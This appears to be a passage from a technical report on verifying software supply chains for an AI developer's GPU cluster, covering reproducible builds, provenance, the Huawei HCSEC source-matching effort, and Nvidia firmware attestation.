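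An older Debian test is harder to pass because it changes the conditions between builds to find out what affects the result. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds, the project behind both services, counted 96.3% of the packages for the next release as reproducible in this test.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, measured build reproducibility in Nixpkgs, a package collection whose build instructions fix each download by digest. The share of its Python packages that built reproducibly rose from 28% in December 2017 to 98% in April 2023, while the share for Haskell packages stayed at around 60%.

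### Rates for Python packages on PyPI

Reproducibility rates are much lower on PyPI. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages with two automatic tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. They report that 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt packages, respectively, were identical to the originals, but these percentages leave out releases that the tools could not build at all. The table gives shares of all 10,449 releases.

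| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| The tool built a package | 68% | 57% |
| The package was identical to the one on PyPI | 10% | 11% |
| The package was equivalent once harmless differences were ignored | 34% | 42% |

Nixpkgs reaches 98% with Python packages, so the language itself is evidently not the obstacle. Nixpkgs controls and records how it builds each package, while PyPI accepts files that maintainers have built in any way they like, so anyone rebuilding a PyPI package has to guess the missing details. In 42% of its failures, Macaron could not even identify the source repository or commit.

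To find equivalent packages, Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores differences in comments, line endings and the version of the packaging tool, among other things. Every Python package contains a list of its files' digests, so a trivial difference in one file causes a second difference in the list. The program drops the list and computes the digests itself. An attacker could hide something in whatever the program ignores. The researchers reviewed their rules by hand to exclude this possibility but have no machine-checked proof.

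Google has run OSS Rebuild as a public service since 2025. It also removes harmless differences before comparing builds, then publishes a signed record of each successful rebuild (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). Maintainers don't have to do anything. If a package contains code that is missing from its public source, the service publishes no record.

However, an operator can't treat a missing rebuild record as a sign of malware, because many legitimate packages also fail to rebuild. Two failures on LiteLLM had causes unrelated to malware: OSS Rebuild did not support the build tool used by version 1.83.13, and Macaron lacked a dependency for a test version of 1.84.0.

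If the 300 monthly updates on the example cluster behaved like Dietrich and White's sample, OSS Rebuild's results would divide them as follows:

- 126 updates would pass, counting equivalent packages.
- 130 would fail to build.
- 44 would build but differ from the original, or come from a source that nobody could confirm.

The tools need little computing time. The researchers ran both on one Apple computer for about 24 days, or roughly three minutes per release, so 300 updates a month would take about 15 hours. Most of the effort would go into the other 174 updates. Much of that work should be needed only once per package, because a corrected set of build instructions will often work for the next version too.

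### PyTorch and code compiled for GPUs

None of these PyPI figures apply to PyTorch, which consists largely of compiled C++ and GPU code. Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled parts, which neither tool can build.

PyTorch's source is public, so anyone can build it, but matching the official files is harder. Developers normally compile its GPU code with nvcc, Nvidia's closed-source compiler. By default, nvcc can embed in its output the name of a temporary file that changes between builds, although it has an option that keeps the name constant. PyTorch also relies on Nvidia libraries that come without source, so nobody outside Nvidia can rebuild them.

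Even when a rebuild matches perfectly, it may not verify the instructions the GPU executes. Programs can contain GPU code in an intermediate form called PTX. A rebuild checks the PTX, but it doesn't check the driver's translation of PTX into machine instructions on the host.

An AI developer that builds its own copy of PyTorch doesn't have to match the official files. It would run the build on two machines with separate administrators, compare the results, and install its own version. An attacker who had taken over PyTorch's build servers would then gain nothing, unless the developer's builds downloaded something from those servers. Both machines would still depend on nvcc.

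### How much additional rebuilders help

Suppose an attacker has replaced the vendor's file, and the operator installs it only if k rebuilders all confirm its digest. If the attacker controls each rebuilder independently with probability c, the chance that all of them confirm the bad file is c^k. With c = 5%, the chance is 5% for one rebuilder and 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, for three.

Rebuilders are never fully independent, because they share compilers and base images. Let q be the probability that the attacker has compromised something they all use. The chance of a false endorsement is then:

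q + (1 − q) × c^k

| Rebuilders | Fully independent | With a shared risk of q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

The values of c and q are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar values. After the second or third rebuilder, nearly all the remaining risk comes from what the rebuilders share, and adding more of them does not reduce it.

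Requiring all rebuilders to agree also lets any one of them block an update. If each of three rebuilders has a 5% chance of being compromised, there is a 14% chance that the attacker controls at least one and could use it to hold back a security fix. If the operator accepts two confirmations out of three, the attacker needs two rebuilders to block a fix, but the chance of a false endorsement rises to 0.73%, and shared risks would raise it further.

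Levsen counts five or six independent rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. They can all run the same program, rebuilderd. Debian's rebuilders also install the same compiler package as the original build server, because a different compiler would usually produce different bytes. If that package contains a backdoor, every Debian rebuilder will reproduce its effects and report a match.

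### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's answer

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an extreme case of such a backdoor. His malicious compiler recognises two programs. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both tricks to the new compiler.

The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler produces another malicious one. Ordinary rebuilding doesn't reveal the attack, since every rebuilder would use the malicious compiler and get the same result.

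David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, T, from a different origin. To test compiler A, which normally compiles itself, the tester does the following:

```
stage 1 = A's source code, compiled with T
stage 2 = A's source code, compiled with stage 1
```

Stage 1's bytes differ from A's because T generates different machine code. But stage 1 should do the same job as an untampered A, because it comes from A's source. Compiling that source again with stage 1 produces stage 2, which should therefore be identical to A. If A has Thompson's tricks hidden in it, stage 2 will lack them and the digests will differ.

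T can contain backdoors, as long as none of them recognises A's source and inserts the same backdoor that A would. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to plant matching backdoors in two unrelated compilers. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the standard free compiler on Linux, with Intel's compiler as T.

The test requires A's source code and a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It shows only that A matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. Nobody can apply the test to nvcc without Nvidia's source code. Clang, an open-source compiler, can replace nvcc for some GPU code, but it normally uses Nvidia's closed-source program to produce the final machine instructions.

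### Provenance, SLSA and Sigstore

Provenance is a signed record of the source, build system and steps that produced a file. A file can have either provenance or reproducibility without the other. Checking provenance takes a fraction of a second, but the operator has to trust the build system that wrote the record.

SLSA, the grading scheme that RAND uses, has three levels for builds:

| Build level | Requirement |
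|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor publishes provenance, which may be easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach |

Many open-source projects sign with Sigstore, a free service that lets them sign without storing a long-lived secret key. A build on GitHub can get a short-lived token that identifies its repository and workflow. It presents the token to Sigstore, which issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a temporary key. The build signs the package or its provenance with that key, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. Users can then check that the certificate names the repository and workflow they expect.

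### Valid provenance on malicious packages

In the May 2026 attack on TanStack, the attacker planted code in a cache that the project's release workflow later used. While the workflow ran, this code read a token from memory and used it to publish and sign malicious packages. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that the attacker did not modify the release workflow. The packages' provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch.

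StepSecurity and others described this provenance as Level 3, but according to SLSA (2026), npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, even though the signatures were valid. Level 3 forbids one build from planting entries in another build's cache, which is what the attacker did, so a service that met Level 3 would have stopped this attack. SLSA is defending its own scheme, but the rule is clear. An operator that applied RAND's SL4 requirement strictly would have to reject every package with no better provenance than npm's.

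An independent rebuild would have exposed the TanStack attack, because the rebuilder would not have used the poisoned cache and would have got a clean package that didn't match the published one. Checking that the package came from the expected source would not have helped, because the source was correct. Both workflow runs ended in failure even though they had published packages, but standard provenance checkers don't check for that.

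In the October LiteLLM incident, checking the container image's source against the expected one would have been enough to reject it. The image had a valid signature, but its build record listed a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, as the source, according to Help Net Security. A program that compared this with a previously recorded address would have rejected the image, but a person could easily have missed the hyphen.

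Provenance is therefore useful only if the operator decides in advance what it should contain. For each package, the operator should record the expected repository, workflow and build service, and block any release that differs until someone has investigated. This will sometimes stop an honest release, for example when a project moves to another GitHub account, as the Python package alabaster did.

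The same rule applies to rebuilding. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM's official source for version 1.107.0 was clean. But a rebuilder that took the source address from the build record could have reproduced the malware and reported a match. When a package has provenance, Macaron does use it to find the source.

Provenance can also point to the wrong source without anyone having falsified it. The provenance of freezegun 1.5.2 named the commit that started the release, but the workflow changed the version number after that. Macaron built from the named commit and got version 1.5.1. Its developers have since fixed the problem.

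### Which attacks rebuilding catches

Rebuilding catches code that enters between the source and the finished file, but not code that is already in the source, because every rebuilder will compile that code too.

| Attack | Independent rebuild | Provenance with an expected source |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Yes, for anyone with the source code | No: the vendor's own build server used the vendor's own repository |
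| LiteLLM, March | Yes: the malicious code was not in the source | Yes, if the operator requires provenance, because a stolen upload token alone can't produce it |
| TanStack | Yes | No: the record named the real source |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes, from the real repository | Yes, for the container image |
| xz | Only from the repository, not from the release archive | No: a trusted maintainer published the release |
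| Malicious change in the public source | No | No |

Whether a rebuild would have exposed the xz backdoor depends on which source files the rebuilder used. Debian built its package from the release archive, which contained the malicious build script. In a 2026 FOSDEM talk, Suozzo pointed out that the backdoored package was fully reproducible. A rebuild from the project's repository, which lacked that script, would have produced a different library and left the backdoor inactive. Rebuilders should therefore start from the same files that the reviewers read.

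Suozzo's team responded to the xz attack by monitoring builds as well as repeating them. OSS Rebuild can record which programs a build starts, which files they read and write, and what they download. The malicious xz build read test files that earlier versions had never used, even though the tests were switched off. It also used `head`, a program that prints the beginning of a file, to write compiled code, which normally only a compiler does. These signs are obvious in hindsight, and an attacker who knows the detection rules can try to avoid them. But reviewers still have something specific to look for, because most builds change little from one version to the next.

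The recordings also help explain mismatches that tampering didn't cause. For example, a build that reads the processor's details may be adjusting the number of parallel jobs to the machine.

Independent rebuilding requires the source code. SolarWinds's customers received only the finished program, so none of them could have rebuilt Orion and found the difference.

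## The Huawei evaluation centre and source code that did not match the product

A customer that receives only finished programs can ask the vendor for the source code. The British government got access to the source code of Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment British phone and internet providers had installed in their networks. A review centre opened in 2010, but for years its staff could not show that the code they read was the code Huawei had used to build the software in those networks.

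### Who ran the centre

Huawei and the British government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to reduce the risks of using the company's equipment in critical infrastructure. Huawei owned and funded the centre, under a budget it agreed with the government each year. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led on technical matters for the government until its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over that role.

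According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, every employee needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff. That year it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators.

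The government created the Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments and the operators BT and Vodafone. The government paid for a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and the auditors reported no major concerns between 2018 and 2021. All members, including Huawei's, agreed to each annual report in those years, which makes the reports' criticisms more credible than if the government had written them alone.

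### The attempts to match source and product

The reviewers read source code, but the networks ran binaries (compiled machine code). To check that the two matched, the centre had to build each product from source and compare the result with Huawei's release. It had to be able to explain every difference, though it did not require identical bytes, as a strict reproducible build would. Without this check, reviewers could approve clean source code while the network ran something else, as happened to SolarWinds's customers.

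The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the complete code and its build environments. It delivered all the code again in 2017, three months ahead of schedule, and every new package contained more code than the old one. The centre had probably been reviewing incomplete code for about six years. The Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

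| Year | Result |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt failed because the source code was incomplete |
| 2017 | Huawei and the centre worked on four pilot products and got one, a broadband head end, to build consistently |
| 2018 | No operator could install that version, because it depended on other versions that British networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products, which were for 4G radio, 4G core networks and optical transmission |
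| 2019 | The centre verified eight product builds |
| 2020 | Huawei supplied eight product builds that met the requirement |

The reports do not name the eight builds or say whether the eight in 2020 were the same as those in 2019. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, so most of the software it examined that year probably had no verified match.

Matching the source code to the product for the broadband head end took a great deal of work from both sides, but it protected nobody because no network ran that version. A match covers only one release, so the customer needs a new match for every update.

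Even after eight successful matches, the NCSC described matching as a special project for Britain, separate from Huawei's normal way of building software, and doubted that it would last. Huawei promised matching builds for the official releases of all network products sold in Britain from December 2020. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) is the last published report in the series that covers this promise, but the period it reviews ends in December 2020, too early to show whether Huawei kept it.

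### Huawei's build process

The centre investigated why matching was so difficult and found that Huawei had little control over what went into a build. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists the defects:

- The virtual machines that ran the builds were not clean at the start. Many contained leftovers from earlier builds and source code that sometimes had nothing to do with the product.
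- Some compilers and other tools were long out of support. Some gave different output from the same input, or changed how they optimised the code according to settings on the machine.
- Different teams managed their source code in different ways. Two components with the same version number could differ significantly, and some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.

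A digest would have helped little here because even Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. The version number was also unreliable, so an engineer who had fixed a flaw in one build could not assume the next build included the fix.

Huawei already knew about these problems. British officials first demanded proper control of code and build tools in 2010. The centre described many of the defects in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings, and the centre found the same problems again in 2018. By then the centre and the NCSC had agreed that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch, and they questioned whether matching individual products to their source code was still worth the effort.

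Huawei also supplied different software to different customers. In 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of its 5G base station. Huawei called them a single product line, but the patches that distinguished them were so large that the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately.

### Old and duplicated components

The centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include the company's improvements. It counted copies of OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that often handles data from strangers:

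| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 OpenSSL versions | 6, from 2 versions |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 versions | 17, from 3 versions |
| Smaller fragments | From 10 versions | Unchanged |

When someone discloses a flaw in OpenSSL, the vendor has to fix every copy. The earlier version had 374 full or partial copies, so Huawei could easily have missed some. The later version had only 23, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some disclosed as early as 2006.

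The centre also looked for functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the available memory, a common cause of security holes. In the binary for a part of the base station exposed to outside traffic, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions. In some source files, programmers had redefined a function with "SAFE" in its name so that it called the unsafe version. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. A reviewer who searched the source for the unsafe function's usual name could have missed these calls, so there is good reason to examine the binary too.

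A more serious problem was an old third-party operating system that Huawei used on a very large number of circuit boards. All programs on it shared the same memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Its regular support ended in 2020, but Huawei meant to keep many of the products in service for longer. Work on the networks began 18 months after the NCSC discovered the problem.

By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. They fixed another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life. That left 25% still to fix. Some boards needed new hardware, and engineers often had to work on them on site.

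### How the Board's assurance changed

The HCSEC Oversight Board told the government in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* that the centre had provided assurance that the risks "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board repeated this in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) and, according to the official summary in its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), in its third report.

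| Report | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| First (2014–15), 2016 and 2017 | Sufficient mitigation of any risks to national security |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | Limited assurance, with no material progress on the earlier problems |
| 2020 | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality, but the NCSC expected to offer better assurance if a planned telecoms security law worked as intended |

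The first three conclusions look too generous in hindsight, because nobody had yet matched any product to its source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board recalled a year later that the 2017 report had described both the incomplete code and the failure to build a product consistently. That report's overall conclusion still did not change.

The Board's later phrase, "limited assurance", referred to how well Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment over the long term. The Board said explicitly that the phrase did not mean the networks had become more vulnerable.

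### What Huawei promised and delivered

Huawei thanked the Board for its feedback in 2018 and said it was committed to fixing the problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues*. That autumn the Board asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. The document Huawei sent mostly covered the product's security functions and the company's intended procedures, and only a short part dealt with changes to how Huawei developed software. Huawei got another four weeks but made no substantive progress.

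Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software across the company. The NCSC called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". A year later, the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable allocation of the money. The Board was also wary because Huawei had made strong commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement.

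Huawei was better at fixing individual problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to the network, and Huawei patched them on time. But the patch added a command that switched off other protections, so even an urgent security fix needed a review of its own. In 2020 Huawei rewrote some of the faulty code and fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but the centre still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

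### Bad engineering and deliberate backdoors

The reports document bad engineering in detail but do not report a deliberate backdoor. In 2019 and 2020, the NCSC stated that it "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference". It blamed poor engineering and poor basic security practice, and warned that a range of attackers could exploit the resulting flaws. As of the 2020 report, it did not know of anyone having exploited them in Britain.

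That statement covers only the defects the centre found, and does not mean that Huawei's products had no backdoors. The centre could not rule out backdoors in a product whose source code it had not matched to the binary, though its staff also analysed binaries directly, which gave them some chance of finding hidden code. Such untidy software would have been a good place to hide a deliberate flaw, but the reports contain no evidence that anyone did so.

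The HCSEC Oversight Board noted that even a successful match between source code and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

### What to demand from a vendor

A customer offered source access should settle the following points before buying the product:

| Demand | What happened with Huawei |
|---|---|
| The complete source code, including the vendor's changes to open-source components | The centre received only part of the code until 2017 |
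| Build instructions, and a copy of the build environment with the exact version of every tool | The centre could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments |
| A digest for every release, including patches, that the customer's own build must match | The first matched version never went into use |
| The same release for all customers | Four operators had five versions of one base station |
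| A list of outside components and the dates when their support ends | The operating system's support ended before the products' service life |
| A free choice of which products to examine | In 2020 a contractual matter restricted the NCSC's choice |

The contract should also let the customer refuse a release that doesn't match. The NCSC could order Huawei to make particular repairs in an emergency, and did so once in 2019, but it could not quickly remove equipment already installed across the country.

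Few customers could push a vendor harder than the British government did. It had an intelligence agency, about 40 vetted specialists and the attention of Huawei's senior management. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2018, its experts had Huawei's engineers run queries on the company's live development database. With this access Britain eventually got the full source code, repairs to hundreds of flaws and at least eight matching builds, but not a build process that routinely produced matches.

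Source access can also suffer for reasons neither side controls. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist that also covered the centre, which then had trouble buying some of its testing tools. The centre moved to a separate company in November 2020 to escape the listing. After the United States tightened its rules that year, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them.

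An AI developer has less influence than a government but an easier task, because it needs to check fewer products. On the example cluster, one matching build of a driver would cover all 10,000 hosts. But RAND's SL3 allows only seven days to install a critical fix on production systems. The developer can meet that deadline only if the vendor's normal build process already produces a matching file, so it should ask to rebuild several past releases before signing the contract.

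## Closed-source drivers, libraries and firmware

Few customers get the kind of source access Britain got from Huawei. For much of the software on a GPU host, the vendor provides only a binary and a signature.

### What is open and what is closed

The table covers a current host with Nvidia GPUs and network cards.

| Component | Source code | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel modules | Open | Read the source, rebuild the modules and install its own copy |
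| User-space GPU driver (the libraries through which programs use the GPU) | Closed | Check the package's signature or digest; examine the binary |
| GPU firmware | Closed | Rely on the GPU to reject files without Nvidia's signature; compare digests with Nvidia's published values |
| CUDA libraries | Mostly closed, including cuBLAS for matrix multiplication; NCCL, for communication between GPUs, is open | Rebuild the open ones; for the rest, the same as for the user-space driver |
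| Network-card firmware | Closed, though the Linux driver is open | Rely on the card's signature check; compare digests on recent models |
| Management-controller firmware | Depends on the server maker; some use OpenBMC, an open-source project | Usually only verify the maker's signature |
| Processor microcode | Closed, and Intel also encrypts it | Rely on the processor's signature check; read the version number |

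Nvidia publishes the source of its open kernel modules with every driver release, and its Blackwell and later GPUs work only with these modules. An operator can leave out the prebuilt modules during installation and build its own. However, the modules and the closed user-space driver must have the same version number, so an operator that updates the modules to get a fix must also install new closed code.

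The open modules also depend on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU that runs closed firmware. The GSP initialises the GPU and manages its resources, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues. The researchers had to work out much of the GPU's security design from Nvidia's patents, an Nvidia conference talk and the traffic between driver and chip. They couldn't establish which of two security processors handles attestation, because the talk and the patents conflict.

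Some firmware comes through a second company. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) offers fixed firmware for Nvidia's ConnectX network cards on Dell's download pages, but sends owners of two other Nvidia cards to Nvidia for theirs. The operator has to follow both sources, and an attacker could target either.

### How a GPU checks its firmware

Nvidia's process for recent data-centre GPUs has five steps:

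1. **Keys in hardware.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into fuses on each chip. Nvidia says that software, firmware and the host never get access to this key. The chip also holds what it needs to check Nvidia's signatures.
2. **Signature check.** A security processor on the chip starts first. The driver sends it the GSP firmware, and it checks Nvidia's signature before starting that firmware. The hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.
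3. **Measurement.** The GPU records digests and settings that describe its firmware and hardware configuration.
4. **Signed report.** A checking program, called the verifier, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns its measurements together with this number, signed with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia. The random number prevents an attacker from sending an old report again.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version.

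Measured boot records digests during startup, and attestation proves them to a verifier. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that when the GPU is in confidential computing mode, which shields its data from the host, programs can use it only after attestation succeeds.

A ConnectX-8 network card similarly reports digests of its firmware and configuration. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also lists a field for debug tokens, which unlock special functions for customer support or testing. The reference value for that field is zero, so a card with an active token fails the comparison.

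The driver measurements in the GPU's report cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver's kernel module, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A user of Nvidia's developer forum loaded a modified kernel module, and the GPU still passed. The operator therefore has to verify the module separately, for example through a measured and signed operating-system image.

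Attestation can also fail for harmless reasons. Nvidia warns that some older drivers report a mismatch after its diagnostics switch off a faulty memory channel. Such repairs are likely in a cluster with 80,000 GPUs, and staff who see several false alarms may ignore a real one.

### Why a poisoned release can pass

Nvidia generates the reference values during the driver and firmware builds, then signs them. If an attacker adds malicious code to the build, the reference values will match the malicious version.

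| Attack | Signature check | Comparison with Nvidia's values |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file after Nvidia has signed it | Fails | Not reached |
| Someone installs an old signed version with a known flaw | Passes, unless the GPU blocks old versions | Usually passes, but reveals the version |
| A thief signs malicious firmware with a stolen key | Passes | Should fail, unless the thief can also sign and supply reference values |
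| An attacker controls Nvidia's build system | Passes | Passes |

Using another company's verifier doesn't solve this. Intel offers one that works with Nvidia's, but Nvidia's service still checks the GPU against Nvidia's own values.

The SL5 draft has the same gap. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker fully controls the host, because firmware implements all the other protections and anyone who can change it can switch them off. But a malicious release with a valid signature would pass this check and could also switch off those protections.

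The draft also calls for accelerator memory that the host cannot access. This protects the weights from a compromised operating system, but makes the accelerator's firmware the most important software in the enclave. The draft's limit on outgoing data would still slow a theft, because the limit doesn't depend on that firmware.

Blocking a return to older versions can make it harder to recover from a compromised update. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use its Secure AI features with firmware 1.8.0 or later on Hopper boards cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. If 1.8.0 had been compromised, these operators would have had to wait for a clean newer version.

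### Stolen keys and faulty checks

Vendors have lost signing keys several times, and researchers have also found ways around signature checks that required no stolen key.

| Vendor and year | What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Thieves published two expired certificates for signing Windows drivers | Criminals signed malware with them, and Windows could still accept it |
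| MSI, 2023 | Attackers leaked firmware signing keys for 57 products and keys for Intel Boot Guard, a startup check, for 116 | Fuses fix the Boot Guard keys, so MSI could not replace them on machines already sold |
| AMI, 2024 | Researchers found that hundreds of computer models used a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", whose secret half had leaked | An attacker with administrator rights could bypass the check on the operating system's startup files |
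| AMD, 2025 | Processors used an unsuitable hash function to check microcode signatures | Google researchers wrote microcode that made the random-number instruction always return 4 |
| Supermicro, 2025 | Management controllers had flaws in their signature checks | Researchers got them to accept altered firmware, in one case by defeating an earlier fix |

None of these cases involved GPU firmware. The certificates stolen from Nvidia were for Windows drivers, and a company can store its firmware keys much more securely. But the ASUS attackers distributed signed updates through ASUS's own servers, and a similar attack on firmware would be harder to notice because security software rarely inspects firmware.

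Infected software can also reach a server without a targeted attack. Apple said in 2018 that it had found an infected driver on a Supermicro server in one of its labs in 2016, and had concluded that the infection was accidental.

### Source access and outside reviews

Source access under contract is possible even for very valuable software. Microsoft has let selected governments examine Windows source code since 2003. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, the example cluster's GPUs alone would have cost $2.4 billion, so its owner should have some bargaining power. The experience with Huawei suggests asking for both the source code and a build that matches the product.

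A cheaper option is to let an outside firm read the code for all customers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, started a programme for this called SAFE in 2023. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how it works. The vendor gives the reviewer source code, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers, and they agree on the attacks to consider. Reviews come in three scopes:

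- **Scope 1** looks for flaws that could compromise a component.
- **Scope 2** adds the interaction between components.
- **Scope 3** adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to skip a signature check.

The reviewer checks the vendor's fixes and can then write a short public report. For a later release, the reviewer concentrates on what has changed since the version it reviewed before.

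SAFE has no pass or fail, so a customer has to read the report's list of open issues. Nothing is published unless the vendor asks for it, so a customer can't assume that a vendor without a report was never reviewed. The reviewer can also refuse to issue a report if the vendor has withheld too much information.

Kondziela and colleagues, whose employer sells these reviews, do not mention the reviewer building the firmware and comparing it with the vendor's file. Without that step, a SAFE review has the weakness Britain found at Huawei and would miss code added by a compromised build server. It is much better suited to finding ordinary flaws and bad design.

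Vendors use the programme. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) cites a published report on a product from SK hynix, a maker of memory chips and storage drives. A customer can ask for such a report before buying, but one will rarely be ready in time for an urgent update.

### Comparing successive binaries

Customers can look for changes without the source code. A comparison program such as BinDiff translates two versions into machine instructions, matches up their functions and lists those that differ. An analyst reads the changed functions and checks whether they fit the vendor's release notes. For instance, an analyst would not normally expect an update described as a memory error fix to add network code.

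Security researchers routinely compare Windows updates this way to learn which flaws Microsoft has fixed. The method could also have helped SolarWinds's customers detect the attack on its Orion software. When the security company ReversingLabs later compared old Orion releases, it found the attackers' test code in one from October 2019.

Orion was easy to inspect because tools can turn its files back into something close to the original source code. GPU firmware is harder to read, and a new compiler version can change thousands of functions that no programmer touched. Encrypted files such as Intel's microcode can't be compared at all.

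Suppose a firmware file has 50,000 functions, 2% of them change in a monthly release, and an analyst needs ten minutes for each:

50,000 × 2% × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

That is a full-time job for one file, though the assumptions behind the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Developers with the same GPUs could share the work. Reviewers would still miss a backdoor already in the old version, as they would in any audit that covers only changes.

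### Public logs of firmware releases

Public logs like Go's also exist for system software. Google keeps one for its Pixel phones. Apple logs the software of the servers that run its larger AI models, and its devices do not send data to a server whose software is not in the log.

Nvidia's reference-value service has a public list of versions, including those of GPU drivers and of GPU, network-card and switch firmware, according to the IETF, an internet standards body. Anyone can query the list, but Nvidia can change it, and it lacks the proofs that protect Go's checksum log.

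AI developers could make up for some of this by saving the list and its reference values every day and comparing copies. If two developers held different values for the same version, at least one would have reason to stop the update. This would not expose a malicious version sent to everyone, though it would preserve evidence for later.

Nvidia collects IP addresses and unique GPU identities from users of its attestation service, which could help an intruder at Nvidia target one developer's GPUs. Running the verifier locally with saved reference values avoids sending this information for every attestation.

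### A second signature by the owner

With countersigning, a device accepts new firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it. An attacker who has stolen the vendor's key, or even taken over a host, can't install firmware that the owner hasn't approved.

Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for use inside other chips, supports signatures from both a vendor and an owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only Nvidia's signature for Hopper and Blackwell firmware. An AI developer that wants to countersign firmware on a future accelerator has to ask early because chip makers must design security features into the silicon before production begins, as Thiergart and colleagues note.

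Existing hosts allow a partial version:

- The operator can replace the server's preinstalled startup keys with its own and make Linux reject kernel modules that it hasn't signed. Replacing the main key would also have removed AMI's leaked test key.
- The driver loads the GSP firmware from the host's disk at startup, so the operator can include that file in a system image it has signed.
- Other GPU firmware is stored on the card itself. For this, the operator can keep its own list of approved measurements and shut out any GPU that reports something else, even if Nvidia lists the version as genuine.

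A list of approved firmware measurements works like a digest pin, but it detects unapproved firmware only after installation. Countersigning would prevent the installation. Neither protects against a compromised release that the owner has approved.

### Isolating or replacing a component

Isolation works well for parts that don't need access to the weights. The IOMMU, a unit in the processor, limits which areas of the host's memory a device can read. The management controller can sit on a separate network. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode give the controller only basic information about the card's health. Microsoft has rented out H100 machines with confidential mode since 2024.

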